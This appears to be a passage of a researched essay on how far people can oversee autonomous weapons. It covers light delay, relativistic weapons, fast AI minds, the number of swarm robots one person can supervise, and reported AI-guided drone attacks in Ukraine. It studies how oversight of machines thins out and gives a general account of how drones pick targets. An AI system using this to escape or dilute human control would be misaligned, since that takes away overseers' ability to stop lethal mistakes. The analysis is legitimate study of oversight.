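The seconds of warning in the story also depend on when somebody notices the attacker. Spacecraft that share an orbit usually approach each other slowly. One closing at 100 metres per second takes 17 minutes to arrive if it is first noticed 100 kilometres away. Even two satellites moving in opposite directions at geostationary height, which would be very unusual, would take more than two and a half minutes to cross the last 1,000 kilometres between them. The warning shrinks to seconds if the attacker has already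 parked nearby, or if the sensors miss it until the end. A military could respond with better sensors, or by letting the operator at the console act without asking superiors, and either would keep a person in charge.

The article treats dodging and fighting back as one problem, although they need very different levels of authority. A satellite that dodges by mistake wastes fuel and interrupts its work, but one that fires by mistake might start a war. Onboard AI could have permission to dodge without having permission to fire.

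It is also odd that the article considers a person in the loop still feasible on land, at sea and in the air. Even without light delay, the officer facing a fast anti-ship missile in the last section had seven seconds.

Its point about jamming is stronger. A satellite cut off by a jammer, like a jammed drone in Ukraine, must act alone or do nothing. But whether jamming cuts the link depends on the enemy's equipment and on how well the link resists it. The same would be true of a satellite only 500 kilometres up.

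### Steering into an asteroid

Light delay becomes an obstacle farther out. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports an exploratory study during a 21-day simulated mission. Controllers completed all their tasks in real time but only 16.7% with a delay of 20 minutes each way. A controller who waits 40 minutes for each answer can't talk a crew through a repair. But the test involved continuous work with a crew, and the delay would interfere much less with a single yes-or-no decision.

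The DART mission shows that people can have one of the two kinds of control without the other. In September 2022 NASA flew the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, to see whether the impact would change its path. *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* reports that onboard software took over the navigation 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact. The software had to tell the two asteroids apart and hit the smaller, dimmer one. The camera couldn't see Dimorphos for most of that time, so the engineers programmed the software to head for Didymos until it could reliably detect Dimorphos. It first did so 73 minutes before impact, and began steering towards Dimorphos 23 minutes later.

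Davis (2024), writing for the Planetary Society, notes that signals from DART took 38 seconds to reach Earth, which ruled out real-time intervention. This is true of the final steering, because a picture sent in the last 76 seconds could not have led to a correction in time, and DART had to keep correcting until it struck about 25 metres from its aim point. But between the first detection and the impact, light could have made the round trip 57 times. Light delay alone would not have stopped someone on Earth from looking at the picture, confirming that the software had found the right asteroid and telling it to continue.

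People picked DART's target asteroid before launch, so its software had almost no freedom in choosing the target but a good deal in how to reach it. Space agencies usually work this way. *Autonomous Exploration of Small Bodies Toward Greater Autonomy for Deep Space Missions* describes how earlier missions to asteroids and comets let the spacecraft act alone only in short windows, with careful human checks before and after. Controllers also used what they already knew about the target to restrict what the spacecraft could do. These missions are encouraging evidence that people can direct a machine they can't reach in time. The evidence applies only partly to war, where targets can dodge or hide and a passenger ship can be mistaken for a target.

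### Near the speed of light

Light delay would cause much stranger problems for ships and weapons that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. None exist, and no current engine could reach such speeds, but the physics is understood well enough to predict what would happen if somebody built them.

Writers imagine such objects as weapons because their speed alone makes them destructive, even without an explosive. According to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), one kilogram moving at 30% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a megaton of TNT, roughly the yield of a large nuclear weapon.

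Such a weapon would also arrive soon after the news of its launch. If it covers a distance d at speed v, it arrives after a time d/v. Light from the launch travels at speed c and arrives after d/c. A defender who sees the launch therefore has

warning time = d/v − d/c

The table applies this to a launch from one light-hour away, which is a little over a billion kilometres. A point that far from the Sun would lie between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn.

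| Speed of the weapon | Flight time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 99% | 61 minutes | 36 seconds |

If a weapon flies for an hour at 99% of light speed, the defender knows about it for only the last 36 seconds. Asking a headquarters 3 million kilometres away and getting an answer would take 20 of those seconds.

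These numbers are for a weapon that starts at full speed, so the actual warning would probably be longer. To reach 90% of light speed from rest within one light-hour, the weapon would have to accelerate at about 11,000 g or more. At a steady 1 g, reaching that speed would take two years and about 1.25 light-years, and light from its departure would reach the target about nine months before the weapon did. A longer flight at constant speed also gives more warning. A weapon launched from the nearest star at a constant 99% of light speed would arrive about 16 days after the light from its launch.

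All this helps only a defender who notices the launch and understands what it is. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), two physicists at the US arms company Raytheon, suggest another way to spot such an object in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*. Space is full of faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe, and an object moving extremely close to light speed would scatter it in a recognisable way, perhaps detectable from far off. This would help a defender who had missed the launch, but it can't provide more time than the formula allows, because the scattered radiation sets out later than the light from the launch and travels no faster.

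Two fast ships that meet in space would also have little time to fight. Suppose they pass close to each other at a relative speed of 10% of light speed, about 30,000 kilometres per second, with weapons that reach 30,000 kilometres. They would be in range for two seconds, which is too short for anyone to choose targets by hand. But a telescope that spotted the other ship at 10 million kilometres would give the crew about five minutes to decide whether to fight. They could authorise the attack in advance and let software carry it out, accepting that it might miss a late change, such as a signal of surrender.

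### Out of reach of orders

A ship that keeps accelerating can put itself beyond the reach of orders altogether. Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel*, worked out when this happens. For a ship with a constant acceleration a, as people on board would measure it, the last moment to send a signal that can catch it is

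c/a after departure

At 1 g this is 0.97 years. By then the ship has covered about 0.4 light-years and is moving at 71% of light speed. A signal sent from the ship's starting point after that is always faster than the ship but never catches up, because the ship's speed keeps getting closer to that of light and the signal gains on it more and more slowly.

The ship can send messages home throughout the flight, so people there can learn about a problem but be unable to answer. To get a reply while the engines are still running, the crew would have to ask within about eight months of departure by the ship's clock.

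The limit applies only while the ship is accelerating. Signals can catch up once it switches off its engines, and accelerating forever would take infinite energy. Messerschmitt and colleagues therefore also considered a ship that speeds up for half its journey and slows down for the other half. On a trip of 1,000 light-years at 1 g, about 13.5 years would pass on board. During the trip, the crew would receive only the first 1.9 years of messages from home, and the rest would arrive after landing.

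The article *Communicating with a relativistic spacecraft gets pretty weird* quotes the researchers' conclusion that such spacecraft "and their astronauts must function largely autonomously". A ship that has to act without orders from home can still have people on board, like these astronauts, to give orders.

### Captains and machines

When home is too far away to ask, someone or something on board must decide. Distance is often also given as a reason why this must be a machine, but that conclusion needs separate support, such as an engagement too short for anyone on board to follow.

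For centuries, naval captains worked without orders from home. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* recalls that sailors once waited months for a message to cross an ocean. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* mentions that Ferdinand Magellan's expedition, which left Spain in 1519, was out of touch for three years. Rulers dealt with these delays by delegating to people. According to Sandberg, an empire could not hold a province if rebels could dig in before troops arrived from the capital, and one remedy was to give local governors the power to respond.

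Those captains were far from their governments, but they usually had time to think. Two sailing ships that sighted each other at 20 kilometres and closed at 5 metres per second would take more than an hour to meet. A captain could study the other ship's flag and movements, talk to the officers and reread the orders. A spaceship's crew could do the same at any distance from Earth if the enemy took an hour to come into range.

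Having people on the spot does not keep a government in control, though. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Belgium, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Onboard AI would have had the same problem, since it could have followed old orders perfectly without receiving news that the war was ending.

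A crew is also expensive. People need air, food and a way home, and they can't survive the accelerations that a machine can. A small satellite, or a drone that waits at sea for months, can't realistically carry a crew. In those cases distance does favour a machine, but only because the designers have already decided to leave people out.

A navy could also oversee uncrewed ships from a crewed ship nearby. ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017) describes a similar plan for astronauts in orbit around Mars to operate robots on its surface in real time, which nobody on Earth could do. The crew could be up to 37,000 kilometres away and still keep the signal's round trip to a quarter of a second, the delay that did no harm in Thirtyacre's dogfights. A simple approval with a two-second round trip could come from 300,000 kilometres away, most of the distance from the Earth to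 the Moon. But the enemy could attack the crewed ship or jam its link.

Distance can even make oversight easier, because it delays weapons much more than messages. A missile moving at 10 kilometres per second is about 30,000 times slower than light. Sandberg puts a missile's flight time at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, long enough for leaders to talk by telephone, and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. The difference can be greater in space, where a missile fired from a million kilometres away at 30 kilometres per second would take more than nine hours to arrive. The people on the target could exchange messages with Earth for most of that time unless they were billions of kilometres away.

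Human control is hardest when a machine is close to its enemy and far from its overseer. An armed drone near Mars that meets an enemy drone 100 kilometres away might have seconds to act, while an answer from Earth takes at least six minutes. A crew orbiting Mars might be able to oversee a fight that lasted a minute, but even a crew on board the drone would be too slow if it lasted a second.

Lasers are an exception to the rule about slow weapons. A laser beam arrives at the same moment as the first sign that it was fired, so there is no warning at any distance. Neither a person nor a machine can react before it hits. Both have to rely on earlier signs, such as an enemy ship turning towards them, and judging what those signs mean may take longer than the laser needs to fire.

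### Minds that run faster than ours

So far the machine on board has been a quick decision-maker, but some writers expect AI that could do as much thinking in a second as a person does in minutes or hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a mind in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, a dropped teacup would sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". (For a fall of one metre it would really be about 75 minutes.)

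A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's would fit 1,000 seconds of thinking into each second on the clock. If it experienced time as people do, a delay of one second would feel like almost 17 minutes, and other delays would stretch in proportion:

| Delay | Clock time | As it would seem to a mind 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to a geostationary satellite and back | 0.24 seconds | 4 minutes |
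| Signal to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| An officer's decision | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Signal to Mars and back, at its farthest | 44 minutes | 31 days |

The case for expecting digital minds much faster than human ones rests mainly on hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes an extract from Bostrom's book, which says that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a human one, even if imitating each firing of a neuron took 1,000 steps in a row. These estimates are forecasts of what hardware might allow, because the speed of a whole mind also depends on how many steps its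 program needs for one thought.

*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, took the idea further. To a mind a million times faster than a human one, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner. Reaching a distant website would seem to take a day or two, and long-distance communication would seem roughly as slow as it was before the telegraph. The post concluded that such minds would grow apart and lose interest in anything far away. Several readers objected that this assumed human impatience, since a fast machine could wait for the answer. One suggested that it might sleep for a few milliseconds.

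That objection matters for weapons too. The harm from waiting one second for a person's answer depends on what the enemy can do in that second, whether the machine sits idle or does 17 minutes' worth of thinking. The test of whether a person has time to decide uses clock time, so a faster mind on board does not by itself make the test harder to pass, though a faster enemy might.

Fast thinking also speeds up only part of a fight. Sandberg points out that engines, rudders and missiles respond slowly compared with a fast controller. Information also takes time to arrive. The ship's radar in the last section needed 10 seconds to confirm a missile, so a machine that could decide in a millisecond would still have to wait for that confirmation or act on weaker evidence. Sandberg thinks the real limit on the speed of decisions may be how much uncertainty people are willing to accept.

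An officer overseeing the machine would find it harder to keep up with its reasoning. In the 20 seconds the officer takes to consider one plan, a mind 1,000 times faster could do as much further planning as a person would in five and a half hours. By the time the approval arrived, it might have found a better plan or discovered that the first was a mistake. The officer could still answer yes or no in time, but would know less and less about what the machine had considered.

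A fast machine would have a similar problem commanding other machines. If an AI on a flagship ran 1,000 times faster than a human mind, an order to a ship 30,000 kilometres away would take a tenth of a second to arrive, and in that time the AI could do as much thinking as a person does in 100 seconds. It could steer that ship directly only if nothing important changed while the orders were on their way. In a fast fight, each ship would have to choose its own moves between messages, even in a fleet with no people aboard.

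## How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor can sit right beside machines that are in no hurry and still have too many of them to watch. Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two times:

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

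If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, is 10. The operator helps each robot in turn while the other nine work. *Fan-out*, a 2004 follow-up paper by Olsen and Wood, gives two extreme cases. Nobody can drive two cars at once, because a car needs steering almost all the time. A factory robot may take a day to set up but then run for months, so one person can look after a great many.

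The formula overestimates how many robots one person can supervise if it assumes that the time per intervention stays the same as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into four parts: checking all the robots to see which one needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations are more varied.

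It is also hard to say how long a machine can work alone. Olsen and Wood used simulated robots that had to reach targets among trees and rocks, and at first timed how long a robot ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people turned robots away from dead ends early and gave only short orders to robots they didn't trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

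This matters for weapons because an operator who trusts the machines too much will leave each one alone for longer and so can run more of them. A high fan-out may therefore come from automation bias as well as from good engineering. Under the original formula, a robot also counts as doing well while it makes progress towards its goal, so a drone flying efficiently towards the wrong target would count as doing well.

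A later correction adds the time that machines spend waiting for the operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a class presentation at MIT, lists three kinds of wait: while the operator understands and solves the drone's problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has not yet reacted to a new situation.

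Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found in simulations that including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones handled nearly everything and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, including the waits cut the prediction by 36%. Putting a person on the loop instead of in it therefore loosens the limit on how many drones one person can supervise but doesn't remove it.

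### A queue of decisions

An invented example shows how waiting builds up. On average, each drone in a group needs a human decision once every 10 minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. Each drone therefore works alone for 580 of every 600 seconds, and the basic formula gives a fan-out of 580 ÷ 20 + 1 = 30.

Now suppose that requests arrive at random, and that decision times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the supervisor is busy for a share b of the time, standard queueing theory gives

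average wait = 20 seconds × b ÷ (1 − b)

| Drones | Supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor turns to a request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% of the time | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 25 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 29 | 97% | 9 minutes 40 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | grows without limit |

With 25 drones the supervisor is idle a sixth of the time, yet a request still waits 100 seconds on average. This is because requests sometimes come in bunches, and the supervisor can't use idle time to answer them in advance. With 30 drones the supervisor has no spare time to clear a backlog, so it keeps growing. In practice a drone might stop and wait for its answer instead of sending more requests. That would limit the length of the queue, but with 60 drones each would spend about half its time waiting.

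Many decisions can also be late even when the average time meets the deadline. Suppose each decision must be finished within 60 seconds of the request. A supervisor with 20 drones who takes requests in order finishes in exactly 60 seconds on average, but misses the deadline for 37% of requests. With 25 drones, the supervisor misses it for 61%. By the time a late decision is made, the drone has lost its chance to attack or, if the supervisor is on the loop, has already attacked.

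Even slow drones can make case-by-case approval unworkable if there are enough of them. Real fighting would probably be worse than the example, because drones that spot the same enemy column would all request approval at once. If all 25 did so, the last request would wait eight minutes.

If two supervisors shared the 25 drones and either could take the next request, the average wait would fall from 100 seconds to about 4. Both would have to know enough about all 25 drones to judge any request, and a military that bought drones to reduce staffing might not want to pay for a second supervisor. The limit in this example therefore depends at least as much on staffing decisions as on the human brain.

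### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on large numbers comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme to develop swarms of air and ground robots for fighting in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

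The commander sat in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. On the main measurement days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, and the two kinds looked the same to the commander. The robots searched for a high-value target while avoiding or disabling mock enemies and bombs.

Commanders could order a group of vehicles to survey a building, surround an area or explore a house, and could draw the area on the map. They could also start the next phase of a plan the team had prepared. Software usually picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route, avoided obstacles and flew home when its battery ran low. In an article from Oregon State University, Julie Adams said commanders weren't driving each vehicle because "a single human can't do that". She compared the commander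 to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these to estimate workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue aloud. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) showed overload.

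That small share of overload was spread over eight of the 12 shifts, but a third of it fell in a single shift, when important visitors came to watch and the team tried to launch everything at once. While most of the visitors were there, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The highest reading came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck near the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their jobs or been knocked out by the enemy. The longest unbroken overload came later in the same shift and lasted three and a half minutes, while the commander was again counting active vehicles. So even with an average workload well inside the normal range, the commander could be overloaded just when it was unclear what the swarm was doing.

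*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, emphasizes these peaks more than the low average. It argues that nobody can choose routes, prevent collisions, assign goals and restore radio links for each aircraft in turn before the situation changes again. It proposes that software handle these details while a person stays in command, much as the OFFSET commanders already worked.

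The result is also limited because there were only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system. Other people watched for safety problems and changed batteries. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates used a typical value for visual workload, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job. Stress probably pushed some estimates up, because it also raises the heart rate.

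The study's greatest limitation as evidence about armed swarms is its task. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and software looked up what each tag meant, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure in a doorway was a soldier. The study also measured the commanders' workload but not how many of the robots' mistakes they would have caught. It is good evidence that one trained person can direct about a hundred robots, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could judge a hundred attacks.

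### Orders to a group

The programme's other main team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, had a similar result with a different interface. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, using gestures that worked on laptops, touchscreens and headsets. They point out that an operator's effort grows in step with the number of robots when the robots work independently, but can grow faster when they must cooperate closely. For example, if two robots are pushing the corners of a box, the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Software that coordinates the robots takes over that work.

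An officer could also command a swarm by voice, saying "Search the two streets north of the river and report any vehicles" and letting software turn this into tasks. That is quicker than drawing areas and choosing from menus, but Olsen and Wood thought that giving the command was only a minor part of an intervention when one person had many robots. Voice doesn't speed up the thinking beforehand, and it adds a chance of misunderstanding, for instance if the software includes a street that the officer didn't mean.

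An officer who gives the machines only a goal leaves even the choice of tactics to them. The machines can keep following such an order if the link is lost. *GURU* recounts that an earlier DARPA programme, CODE, had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft in trials that included periods without communications. During those periods, the commander could influence the aircraft only through orders already given.

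Most current military swarms are less advanced than the word suggests. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes today's technology as one operator with several machines and says that forces in Ukraine have not used swarms on any meaningful scale. Ukrainian units do, however, use small groups of drones whose software selects which one attacks first.

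Each interceptor drone Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones currently needs its own pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, wants one operator to manage several. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that Brave1 also wants interception to be fully autonomous, with people still controlling the choice of targets.

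A Brave1 participant has tested, in combat in the Kharkiv region, a system that automates 95% of an interception. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the drone then flies to the target, identifies it and attacks it. A person still orders the attack, but does so before the drone has identified the target for itself.

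Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, plans to build ALITA, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that ALITA will need people only at the last step. That step could still cause a long queue. If 64 attackers arrived together and one person spent 20 seconds on each approval, the person would not reach the last attacker for 21 minutes. A Shahed attack drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover 63 kilometres in that time. With 3 seconds for each approval, the wait would be about 3 minutes, but the person could do little more than press a button.

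A quick check is easier to defend here than in most uses of force, because the targets are meant to be uncrewed and shooting down a friendly drone by mistake wastes money. But a crewed aircraft might be among the targets, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. The operator could therefore approve clear cases together and spend the time on doubtful ones, but only if the software can tell which cases are doubtful.

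### What one approval covers

Such grouping can reduce the supervisor's workload without preserving oversight. In the queueing example, the 25 drones could be split into five groups of five, with each group requesting one decision every 10 minutes. If each decision still takes 20 seconds, the supervisor is busy only 17% of the time and a request waits an average of 4 seconds. But if every drone has its own target, each decision covers five targets, which leaves the supervisor an average of 4 seconds to consider each one.

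If the supervisor still spends 20 seconds on each target, a group of five takes 100 seconds. The supervisor is still busy 83% of the time, but the average wait rises from 100 seconds to five minutes because the work arrives in larger batches. Grouping saves the supervisor time only if each target gets less attention.

Approving a group of targets with one decision can be a reasonable trade-off. If five drones have found five tanks in one column on an empty road, the main questions are the same for all of them: whether the column is hostile, whether civilians are nearby and whether the attack is worth making. One careful decision may be better than five hurried ones. But if one of the five vehicles is an ambulance, an officer who looks only at the column may miss it. Even if software identified 98% of targets correctly and its errors were independent, a group of five would contain at least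 one mistake about 10% of the time, and a group of 64 would 73% of the time.

A commander who approves a group therefore judges a type of target, a place and a time, and relies on the machines to apply that judgement correctly to each case. This can still be meaningful control if the group is uniform and the area is well known, but it is not human approval of every attack.

### Why swarms are harder to predict

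A commander can't predict the result of a group order without knowing how the machines behave together, and tests of a single drone can't show that. The OFFSET robots planned their own routes, but when many set off at once, they often blocked each other. Adams's team had used a simulator to test for congestion before the exercises, but commanders still had to nudge stuck vehicles or give them new orders.

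One reason is that each machine reacts to others that are reacting to it. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testers can't try every combination of positions and movements. Radio links add to the difficulty. The vehicles in Adams's study communicated through a base station and lost contact when buildings blocked the signal. Taranta and colleagues note that two neighbouring robots in that system could exchange data only if both were connected to the station, which made collisions more likely. A wall or a jammer might therefore change how a swarm behaves, even if its software and orders stay the same.

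Small errors can also spread. If 50 drones each have a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless object for an enemy during a mission, and they act separately, a commander should expect one mistaken attack every two missions on average. If the drones instead follow a rule that all of them join in when one attacks, there is a 39% chance that at least one drone makes the mistake and all 50 attack. The average number of drones that attack by mistake rises from half a drone per mission to about 20, although each drone recognises targets as well as before.

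Coordination can also reduce the chance of a mistaken attack, from 39% to about 9% if the swarm attacks only when two drones have independently reported an enemy. The chance could be lower still if both had to report the same object. But a second report adds little if both drones make the same mistake, which may well happen when they run the same software and see the same misleading shape.

A swarm also needs time to settle after an order, while its members adjust to one another. An operator who sends a correction too soon can make matters worse, for example by splitting the swarm into groups that lose contact with each other. Specialists call the benefit of waiting before intervening "neglect benevolence". When a swarm starts to behave strangely, its supervisor has to guess whether it is still settling or has gone wrong, and waiting to find out leaves less time to stop it.

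## Have drones or uncrewed ships already attacked out of human contact?

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides have reportedly launched drones with humans out of the loop, meaning that no order could reach the drones. This differs from a commander overseeing a hundred robots, who might lose track of some but can usually still send them an order. The best-known cases are a Ukrainian test that reportedly killed soldiers in 2024 and a Russian attack that killed three civilians in July 2026. The evidence for the Russian attack is much stronger.

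### A test near Chasiv Yar

The Ukrainian test became public in June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who plans to build the ALITA interceptor battery. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* summarises his account, in which the Ukrainian military launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI searched an area and attacked what it found.

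Nobody could watch the attack. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Nearly everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who sells autonomous drones and was speaking at a press event. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because it officially has no autonomous weapons. The later flights could show that soldiers had died, but not what killed them. Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily contested towns on the front, so artillery or a piloted drone might have hit them instead.

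Even if the account is accurate, the results were modest. Ten drones hit two or so soldiers and a truck. Several may have attacked the same target, and others may have crashed or found nothing. The account is therefore weak evidence about how well such drones work, but better evidence that somebody tried them, because it embarrasses a government that Kokhanovskyy presumably wants to sell to.

Kokhanovskyy says the project stopped because of government restrictions. Ukraine does not allow AI to make the final choice in attacks on people, although officials at the same event said they were discussing looser rules with defence companies. One academic who spoke to New Scientist suspected another reason: the test had shown that drones were more effective with a person in the loop.

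Small Wars Journal writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But in 2021 a UN panel of experts described a possible earlier case in Libya. It reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had pursued retreating fighters the year before, using weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Its report is good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target.

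### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes in detail.

The Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage had several reasons to think the drone had no pilot. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones they recovered in the city carried cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data was unencrypted, so the experts could look at stored images of the terrain and at code that, they said, showed what kinds of objects the drone was looking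 for.

The missing antenna and radio silence are evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that software selected the target, because a drone with no link can also fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The evidence that software selected the target is in the code, and outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian side's description of it.

Reporters from The New York Times saw two other Molniya drones from Zaporizhzhia and photographed the computer in each. The Insider reports that Nvidia recognised its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots, in the photographs. The Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack. There is strong evidence that Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia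 with pilotless drones that nobody could call back. The evidence that software selected the final target in the fatal attack is fairly good, but it comes from one side in the war.

According to The Insider, Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. On the last stretch, its software, trained on examples to recognise propane tanks, was supposed to find one. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

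People in the Russian military chose to attack a petrol station, and people trained the software to look for propane tanks. The software selected an object at the station but failed to reach it, and the machine killed three people it had not selected. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building, seen the people and turned away, or attacked anyway. The case is good evidence of a deadly attack outside human contact, but less clearly an example of a machine deciding to kill someone.

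The table compares both cases with terminal guidance, an older and more common method in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds.

| Drone | Who chose the place | Who chose the kind of target | What chose the individual target | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot | Yes, while the link worked |
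| 2024 Ukrainian test, as its maker describes it | The people who launched it | The people who prepared the software | Onboard AI | No |
| Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian experts | The Russian operators | The people who trained the software | Onboard AI | No |

Russia had probably used such drones before Zaporizhzhia. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said in an interview that another AI-driven model, the V2U, had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Ukrainian studies of captured V2Us. The drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and observers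 had seen them select targets and fly in coordinated groups, using markings that their cameras could recognise.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same think tank, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Earlier deaths may have gone unrecognised, because a drone that explodes as planned can destroy its computer. An attack without a data link may also leave no video or operator's log, according to Small Wars Journal. This also makes it hard to investigate who was legally responsible.

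Such attacks still seem to be a small part of the drone war. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify targets. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard, known as Walrus, told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Walrus expected that to change within 18 months.

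### How such a drone finds its target

Terminal guidance is the simplest way for a drone to finish an attack alone. WhoWhatWhy watched a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which an operator locked a drone on to an old Lada. The drone then steered itself into a dive at the car, and the operator took back control just before impact. In battle, the drone can keep going if a jammer cuts the link during the dive, as earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could.

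A drone that flies without a pilot from the start also has to find its way. Satellite navigation signals are weak and easy to jam. Software can instead match the view from the drone's camera to stored pictures of the ground, work out the drone's position and correct its course. Russia has given its larger Geran attack drones a system of this kind that uses Google map imagery, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Drones that navigate this way can get lost over ground with few landmarks, or where snow, smoke or shelling has made the view different from the stored pictures.

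Near the target, a different program looks for particular objects. Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, for example of trucks or storage tanks, until it can recognise similar objects in new pictures. It gives each possible target a score, and people decide beforehand how high the score must be for the drone to attack. If they set a lower threshold, the drone will miss fewer real targets but attack more objects that only resemble one.

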